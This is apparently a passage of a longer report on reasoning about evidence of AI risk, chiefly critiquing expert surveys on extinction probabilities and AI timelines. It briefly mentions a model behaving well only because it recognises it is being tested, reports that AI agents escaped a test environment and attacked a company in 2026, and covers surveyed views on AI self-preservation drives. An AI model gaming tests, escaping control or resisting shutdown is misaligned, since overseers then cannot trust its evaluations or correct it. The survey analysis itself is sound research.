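One error is to count the prior belief twice. Because she doubted telepathy, the sceptic in the example judged the first experiment 85% likely to be flawed. If she then treats that 85% as an independent fact about the experiment when working out how much the result should change her belief, the result will look only 1.36 times as probable if telepathy exists as if it doesn't. Her belief will rise from 1% to 1.4%, when it should rise to 16%. If she does this with every replication, her belief will be only about 3% after three successes, when it should be 99%. She may feel careful throughout, since she has a specific reason to doubt each experiment.

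In 1979, 48 students read conflicting studies of the death penalty for the psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues. The students' prior beliefs might have justified rating one study above the other, but in MacCoun's account, the researchers saw the students' main failing as using those ratings as fresh support for the same beliefs. *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models* (2024) studies an extreme version of this mistake, in which researchers look for a picture of Einstein in images that contain only random noise. If they shift each image to where it best matches Einstein's face and then average all the images, the face appears because they used it to line them up.

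A second error is to check only the unwelcome results. In an example from *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), researchers who expect a change to speed up their computer system readily accept an experiment in which it does, but inspect every step if the system slows down. Even if every correction they make is right, the errors that favour their expectation stay in. Welcome evidence can also deserve extra suspicion. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) points out that people who already know what a theory needs may shape new evidence to fit it, which weakens that evidence.

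This problem arose before the Large Hadron Collider started up, when physicists assessed fears that it could create a dangerous black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, raises the possibility that they were under pressure to confirm that the collider was safe, since they did the work in the last months before the start. That is a reason to ask whether anyone checked the reassuring calculations as hard as they would have checked alarming ones, though it doesn't show that the physicists were wrong.

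People can, however, reasonably demand different amounts of evidence before they act. If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, MacCoun's formula for the threshold gives 1 / (1 + 9), so precautions are worthwhile once the danger is more than 10% likely. This threshold affects only the decision to act, and does not justify exaggerating how strongly an experiment suggests that the danger is real.

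The defence also fails if no result could count against the theory. Williams complains in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?* that sceptics demand extraordinary evidence for telepathy and similar powers without making clear how much would be enough. Stating the assumptions as numbers at least lets readers see where people disagree and examine those assumptions. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) reanalysed nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events, and found no good evidence for it. Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that this result depended on an unrealistic prior distribution, and that a more reasonable one gave strong evidence for the effect.

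AI safety tests can tempt researchers to dismiss evidence against their own theories. A dangerous model might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, so a worried researcher can reasonably treat good behaviour as weak evidence of safety. But if bad behaviour would make her more worried, good behaviour has to make her at least slightly less worried. For example, she might give a model a 20% chance of being dangerous, and expect a dangerous model to pass a test 80% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time. A failure should then raise her estimate to 50%, and a pass should lower it to about 17%. An optimist who blames every failure on a badly designed test is also dismissing contrary evidence.

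### Telling reasonable resistance from unreasonable

An expert who rejects a study can check for bias by asking whether she would have made the same criticism if the result had gone the other way. MacCoun reports that in a later experiment by Lord and colleagues, asking this question removed the bias, while telling people to be unbiased did not. Mahoney suggested a stricter version, in which referees judge the method before they see the results. The referees in his own experiment disagreed so much about the method that each study would need several of them.

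An expert's objection should also commit her to a prediction. If she says an AI model behaved badly only because the experimenters' instructions pushed it to, the behaviour should mostly disappear when someone repeats the test with neutral instructions. If it persists, she can look for another fault, but she should be less confident than before.

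## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

When news stories say that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, they are often relying on surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences, using almost identical questions each time. Its samples are large, and it words the same question in several ways, which shows how much the answers depend on wording. Unlike Tetlock, though, it doesn't follow individuals to see how they react to events.

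### Who answered

AI Impacts has run the survey four times: in 2016, summer 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It did not publish the results of the last round until September 2026.

In 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023, it added three conferences and a journal and invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. For the newest round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses (about 10%). AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

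Adding the new venues doesn't seem to have changed the results much. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample.

To get more answers, AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, sends many reminders and pays respondents about $50. It also keeps the invitation vague, describing the topic in 2023 only as "the future of AI progress". Before each launch, its staff ask test respondents to think aloud as they answer, which shows how people understand the questions.

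No respondent sees the whole questionnaire, and most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. AI Impacts explains that in 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some readers have wrongly thought that respondents who weren't shown a question had skipped it.

### Four questions about the worst outcomes

In 2023 each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

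- The general version named "future AI advances" as the cause and set no deadline.
- The control version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline.
- The century version was the general version with the words "within the next 100 years" added. AI Impacts used it for the first time in 2023.

All respondents also answered a separate question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that such machines would exist at some point, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

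| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 5% | 5% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Control version | 10% | 10% | 51% | 661 |
| Century version | not used | 5% | 41% | 655 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 38% | 2,704 |

Respondents gave lower probabilities when asked about a catastrophe within 100 years than when asked about one at any time, as they should, since the first is less likely.

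The control version's median was twice as high as the general version's, which is harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so the control version should get a probability no higher than the general one. Tetlock's experts made a similar mistake when they imagined detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada, and naming a particular danger may have made it easier to picture here too. But the evidence for this is weak, because the shares of respondents who gave 10% or more differ by only four percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size.

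The "extremely bad" question had the same median as the general version but a mean of 9%, compared with the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the general version. The premise of the "extremely bad" question, that machines will surpass people at everything, should if anything make a catastrophe more likely. Its mean was probably lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less room for a large number on any one of them.

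*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the mean answer to the century version of the question, 14.4%, as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk". Like the headlines about the survey, it leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered. AI Impacts sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of these answers, because some respondents named other kinds of disaster when they could write freely.

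### Has the estimate doubled?

Portfolio reports a median of 10% for the general version in December 2024. This figure is comparable with the 5% from 2023 because the wording is the same. Comparing it with the control version's 10% would have shown no change.

Even so, the doubling makes the change look much larger than it was. The mean of the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, up from about 47% in 2023 (weighting each version by its number of answers).

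A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 35, 80

The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.3%, because the last two people contribute 115 of the 163 points. If two of the people who said 5% said 10% instead, the median would rise to 10% but the mean only to 17.3%.

Something like this probably happened in the real survey. People who estimate an unfamiliar probability tend to choose round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10% and few fall in between. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version of the question answered 10% or above, so only a few more had to answer that high for the median to move from 5% to 10%.

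The combined share shifted by four or five points, which is more than chance alone would usually produce in samples this large. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two rounds, and a change in who answered could easily produce a shift of that size. The surveys therefore support the claim that researchers were slightly more worried in late 2024 than a year earlier, but not the claim that they had become twice as worried.

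The median and the mean also treat extreme answers differently, which affects which one a reader should quote. A few careless or extreme answers can raise the mean a lot, while the median hardly depends on whether the most worried researchers say 40% or 90%. But the mean also reflects the views of the large minority who think the danger is serious, which the median hides. In 2024, 26% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 25%.

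### What 5% might mean

A respondent who writes 5% may mean only that the danger is unlikely but too serious to ignore. In that case, there is little point in asking whether the answer should have been 4% or 7%.

Some critics suspect that people who write 5% would, on reflection, give a figure more like 0.01%. This worry comes partly from an experiment (covered in the section on the 2022 forecasting tournament) in which members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the probability is tiny and wants to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. It accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% probably stand for tiny probabilities, but the rounding hardly affects the mean and doesn't affect the median.

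AI Impacts also points to the many answers above 10%. Even if some people wrote 5% to mean a minuscule number, answers of 30% or 50% are hard to explain that way. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, so more thought doesn't seem to lower the estimates.

These are good reasons to think that most of the researchers who answer 5% do not regard the risk as negligible, but much weaker reasons to think that they can tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

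### Tasks and occupations

Wording has its largest effect on the researchers' dates for human-level AI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined answers to each question give a year by which the event has a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
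|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or be very close to it. Yet in the 2023 survey, the date by which machines could do every occupation is 69 years later than the date by which they could do every task. Depending on which question they saw, readers would conclude that researchers expected the change within a working lifetime or about two generations later.

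Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but point out differences in how they asked the two questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought about the job hardest to automate may well give a later date. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This could account for some of the 69-year gap, but surely not all of it.

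Another change in format had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would be able to do all tasks within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second group's. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

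The researchers calculate that date, so no respondent need have given it. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. The choice of curve should matter most for distant dates. If a respondent gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, their probability for 2116 has to be extrapolated, so it depends on which type of curve the researchers chose.

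Grace and colleagues conclude from these results that if unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, even the average answer to any one version is a poor guide to the truth. Answers to the extinction questions were more consistent, with medians all at 5% or 10%, but AI Impacts varied those questions much less. No version broke the path to extinction into stages, for instance, or began with a list of other unlikely disasters.

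### How the dates have moved

Because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same, any bias from the wording should affect every round in a similar way. Changes between rounds can therefore be informative even when the forecast dates are unreliable, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows the day getting warmer.

The forecast date for machines that can do all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. (Portfolio gives 2059 for 2022, which matches the 37-year forecast in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.) The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, which included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by December 2024.

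*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that older predictions tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, although the evidence comes from a small set of predictions. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern well. Their forecasts put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the expected date has come closer much faster than time has passed.

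The researchers' forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay. The expected dates moved one year earlier on average, becoming earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

It is strange that the forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved 13 years while the dates for individual tasks barely moved. One possible explanation is that most of the individual tasks were only a few years away, so their dates had less room to change. Another is that answers about all tasks reflect researchers' general mood about AI, which ChatGPT changed more than it changed their views about individual tasks. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. The date for all occupations is even less stable.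 It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023.

### The people who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't take the survey. Suppose half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They would make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share among all the invited researchers could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given 5% or more, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the nonrespondents.

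The range is even wider for the newest survey. About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and 51% of the answers to the extinction questions were 10% or higher, so the share of all invited researchers who would put the risk that high could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

Neither extreme is plausible. It is more useful to ask how different the silent majority would have to be before the headline changed. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 5%. They amount to 0.15 × 58 = 8.7% of everyone invited. For the true median to fall below 5%, the share of silent researchers who would give at least 5% must be less than

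(50 − 8.7) / 85 = 0.486, or about 49%.

The median for all the invited researchers would therefore fall below 5% if the share giving 5% or more were nine points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. It might then be 3% or 4%, which would still not be reassuring. For only a quarter of all the invited researchers to give 5% or more, the share among non-respondents would have to be about 19%, far below the 58% among respondents.

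AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the real difference is small. The invitation is vague, so most people don't know there will be questions about extinction. Some could leave after looking at the survey, but only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering one. Those people could see at most three pages, and extinction comes up only on the third.

In 2023, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts shows that the median answer would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

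Its best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said this was a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median probability given to extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so the headline number can't be due to activists rushing to fill in the survey.

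Self-selection can have that effect elsewhere, but the AI Impacts sample looks nothing like the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That audience answered an adapted version of the general question, and its mean before the event was 50.5%. The slightly different wording and answer format, and the more than two years since the 2023 survey, may have affected the result, but people who choose to attend an event on a subject are also likely to have strong opinions about it.

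The evidence on whether respondents' backgrounds skewed the results is mixed. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to answer, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But women were only about a tenth of those invited, so this can't have changed the results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to answer, and those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than other respondents. More answers from this group would have raised the survey's overall estimates of catastrophe.

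Some researchers do decline because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined its survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they were worried about what such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts says this could suggest that about 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, though it doubts that the real figure is so high. In 2023, that would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. If none of these people would have given 5% or more, and the remaining non-respondents resembled those who answered, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, so AI Impacts is right that the effect would be small.

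The strongest remaining doubt is whether general interest in AI's future affected who responded, even among people with no strong view about extinction. An invitation to discuss "the future of AI progress" may appeal more to researchers who expect dramatic progress, and they could expect both greater benefits and greater dangers. AI Impacts suggests testing for this by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers.

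Low response rates are normal for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A later survey of AI researchers by University College London had a response rate of 4%. The AI Impacts surveys look good by the standards of their field, but this comparison doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

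The newest survey also left many people off its invitation list because AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These researchers may know the most about the newest systems, but the results don't show whether they are more or less worried than other researchers.

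### How expert are the experts?

AI Impacts' best defence against the charge of bias is that researchers who have barely thought about the subject give the same median, 5%, as everyone else. If that is right, the 5% can't come from careful study of the danger. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and who has about 15 minutes for the whole survey, is probably giving a first impression.

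Technical knowledge might help a researcher judge how quickly AI systems will improve, but it helps much less in predicting how governments would react or whether companies would cooperate. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers may lack expertise in such matters, and treat their answers as one piece of evidence among several.

AI Impacts defends the survey for a more modest purpose, which is to show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. People used to claim that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Half of the researchers surveyed gave at least 5%, which shows that the claim is false whether or not 5% is the right number. This seems the best use of the results, and most of the problems with wording don't affect it, because it requires only that a substantial number of researchers are worried. Even the lowest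 estimate in the example above, 7.5% of about 20,000 people, is 1,500 researchers.

AI Impacts also argues that the rough guesses of many fairly well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes policy. But respondents who read the same papers and news may share an error, and averaging would not remove it.

### Dietterich's objection and the funders

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take the 2023 survey because many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an existential catastrophe. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted.

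He is right that the 5% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome assumes such machines exist, and this matters for anyone who quotes it. A researcher who thought there was only a 50% chance of building them would give a lower probability of disaster overall. But the three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption can't explain the headline result.

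The complaint about viewpoint is harder to settle. AI Impacts notes that half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, which should reduce any impression that the survey is only about doom. Still, every respondent eventually had to put a number on an outcome that AI Impacts had chosen. Researchers at University College London criticise this approach, and their own survey let people describe their concerns in their own words.

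Other critics suspect the funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because both also support work to reduce existential risk from AI. AI Impacts replies that it can easily find money for such surveys and so has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to create it.

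This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that AI Impacts distorts its results. The anonymised answers and the full list of questions are also public, so a critic who distrusts the analysis can repeat it, and Adamczewski has already examined how much the dates depend on it. But public data can't show how researchers would have answered questions that nobody asked, and an organisation that worries about extinction will naturally ask about it, however honest it is.

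### Do the numbers fit the researchers' other opinions?

In the newest survey, 34% of researchers said they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower over the next five years, 34% preferred faster progress and 29% the current speed. Only 9% wanted progress to be much slower, up from 5% in 2023. One might expect most researchers to want slower progress if they really believed that AI had a 10% chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity.

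In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while fewer than half thought this of powerful AI systems with badly chosen goals. In 2023, 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the extinction estimates. Researchers may expect large benefits that justify the danger, and 68% in 2023 thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. They may also worry more about misinformation than extinction because they consider misinformation almost certain and extinction unlikely. The share of respondents who wanted more research on AI safety rose from 49% in 2016 to 72% in 2024.

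But the answers suggest that many researchers aren't firmly committed to their estimates. In 2023 a majority said that the problem of AI systems doing what people literally ask for instead of what they want was very important or one of the most important in the field. Yet they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Someone who had carefully reached a 10% estimate of extinction would probably give it higher priority.

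### Answers from before 2025

AI Impacts published its newest survey 21 months after researchers answered it in December 2024. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on warnings by AI company staff, cites the survey as a broader sample than the dozen people interviewed. The staff spoke after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the company Hugging Face. The survey's respondents answered before that attack and before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed.

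The earlier surveys give some reason to doubt that researchers are more worried now. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, even though the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer.

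## Surveys of other experts, and surveys that ask differently

AI Impacts asks people who publish at AI conferences to estimate probabilities. Surveys of other groups, or with different questions, give very different impressions of how worried experts are. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers what worries them most, about 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably irreversible disaster. The median probability that leaders in AI safety gave for such a disaster was 25%.

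### One worry per researcher

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the UCL survey, which ran for a month in the summer of 2024. The survey team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive, and emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. The final analysis covers 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities and research organisations. The archive includes papers by social scientists who study AI and by scientists in other fields who only use it, so the group is probably broader than the one AI Impacts surveys.

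O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, counting the 7,595 people who started it. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, counting only those in the final analysis. AI Impacts' 15% rate for its own 2023 survey counts everyone who answered any question, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison, though it is still only about half as high.

One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended. The team received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand, because topic-finding software had not helped. One researcher grouped a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then settled on 51 and allowed up to three for each answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that this process was subjective. She did most of the categorizing, and thinks that people who know the debates about AI notice distinctions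 that software would miss.

The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or about 126 people.

That number depends on how the team defined its categories. It put worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and instructions, in a separate category (4.0%). It also had categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories account for at most 12%, since an answer could fall into more than one.

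Karanam points out that existential risk did not reach the top ten concerns. It would rank first, ahead of malicious use, if its five categories were combined. But combining the four categories about how people use AI gives nearly 25%, so bad uses of AI are the bigger worry when both sets of categories are combined.

### How 3% and 5% can both be true

The UCL result can be consistent with the median of 5% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts for extinction or permanent disempowerment, because the two surveys asked different questions. If 100 researchers all put the chance of such a disaster at 5% and feel sure that AI will spread misinformation, 97 of them might name misinformation as their greatest worry and three might name extinction. The median probability would then be 5%, while 3% of the researchers would have named existential risk.

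People often worry this way. A mother may worry most about her son's exams, although she knows there is a small chance that he will be killed on the road.

The subtitle of Karanam's article, *Our survey suggests not*, therefore overstates the result. A researcher who thinks extinction is impossible and one who gives it a 10% chance but worries more about unemployment would give the same answer to the UCL question. Karanam herself says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about alignment and control.

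Still, the two results are hard to reconcile if researchers mean the 5% literally. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how misinformation could be worse than that. Perhaps people don't multiply probability by harm when they decide what to worry about. Or perhaps many researchers write 5% without really believing it, which would fit the other signs in the AI Impacts surveys that they are not firmly committed to their estimates.

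O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, is inevitable, and 51% agreed. Only about 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

### Whether to ask for probabilities

O’Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the chance of extinction gives researchers no way to describe the danger differently. They also think the resulting numbers hide how diverse and uncertain scientific opinion is. They cite earlier sociological work predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

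The point about privileged knowledge is a good one, since AI researchers have had no practice at predicting extinction. The point about uncertainty is weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain, but their open question didn't measure how uncertain each researcher was. It showed that researchers worry about different things, and each may be quite sure of their own fears. AI Impacts also publishes the full spread of the answers to its survey, which shows the disagreement.

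AI Impacts defends asking researchers for probabilities on the grounds that policy relies on guesses anyway. Stating a guess as a number at least lets other people compare it with their own and catch contradictions, such as researchers giving a higher probability to one route to extinction than to extinction by any route. A list of worries allows neither. A government also can't learn from a list whether researchers think a danger has a 1-in-10 or a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, which matters a great deal for how much to spend on preventing it.

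A list of worries is better for finding out what to ask about. A survey could start with the open question and then ask other researchers for probabilities of the harms that came up.

### People who work on existential risk

The 25% comes from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February, before the meeting, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34%, and half the answers fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers.

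Respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the probability of extinction itself below 10%. Others said they would not call it disempowerment if people were no longer in charge but human values still had a large influence.

One reason these leaders are so worried is that worried people choose this career. Take 1,000 imaginary researchers and suppose that some of them move into the field, more often if they are more worried:

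| Estimate of the risk | Researchers | Share who enter the field | Number who enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 350 | 2% | 7 |
| 25% | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| 60% | 50 | 40% | 20 |

The median among all 1,000 is 5%. Among the 57 who enter the field, the median is 25% and the mean is 35%, which almost exactly matches the summit survey. In this example, selection alone produces the whole gap, without anyone learning anything or changing their mind. The same could be true of the real gap, though the example doesn't show that it is.

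The other explanation is that these people have studied the arguments for longest, and that the arguments are good. A cardiologist's opinion about hearts is still valuable even though she chose cardiology. If careful study tends to raise people's estimates, those who have studied most will be both more worried than other researchers and closer to the truth.

A survey of the field at one moment can't separate these explanations. But if studying the subject were the main reason for the gap between 5% and 25%, the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about it should probably have been much more worried than the rest, and they weren't. However, a conference author who reports having thought "a lot" about the subject may have studied it much less than a specialist who has spent ten years on it. It would be most useful to ask people who studied the arguments closely and then went to work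 on something else, but a summit for leaders in the field leaves most of them out.

Critics of the survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had recommended memos by prominent members of the group. The organisers accepted that there is a selection effect in who attends an event about existential risk, but thought that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

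AI researchers are a selected group too. Someone convinced that advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to spend a career making it more capable.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

If studying AI risk raises concern, people who are not worried may not know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked into this. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew various technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

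The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its owners can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated. People in the second saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. They expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

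Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field found that many of these experts didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. One of his terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, but his results give 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

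Another term was "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

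The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of the correlation may come from the roughly ten AI safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were more worried than the other respondents.

Low concern could also cause the unfamiliarity. Forty-two percent of respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and someone who believes that has little reason to read about how to control it.

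In an experiment within his survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short texts: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people want, a broader warning about technology, a dramatic scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance explains low concern, the first three should have made people more worried. Respondents became slightly more worried overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects.

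This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. People also can't learn a literature in a few minutes of reading. A better experiment would pay randomly chosen researchers to spend a month on the best arguments for concern, pay others to read the best arguments against it, and ask both groups for their estimates a year later.

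Two other results make ignorance a less convincing explanation for the sceptics' low estimates. About half of the respondents (51%) expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most didn't know the term instrumental convergence, so people can evidently know the argument without knowing its name. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts. If unfamiliarity with safety terms discredits the low estimates, a sceptic could use this gap to dismiss the high ones.

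### Officials who manage other dangers

National security professionals manage dangers, and few of them build AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87% had worked for the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Because the team sent its 350 invitations through professional contacts, the response rate was high (32%), but the sample doesn't represent the whole profession. Most respondents (93%) had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

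The respondents' estimates varied greatly by outcome, so a headline could make the same people seem very alarmed or fairly calm depending on which estimate it quoted. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and half the answers were between 15% and 75%. Only 26% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more to a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

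Such results are easily misreported, even in the institute's own publicity. The median estimate of the probability of a loss of control was 33%, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expected one. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years, but a median of 33% does not support that.

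The institute also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. This is a question about values, and the AI researchers' surveys leave it out. Of the respondents, 35% would accept only a risk below 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give a figure. So two officials who both put the risk at 3% can disagree about whether to go ahead.

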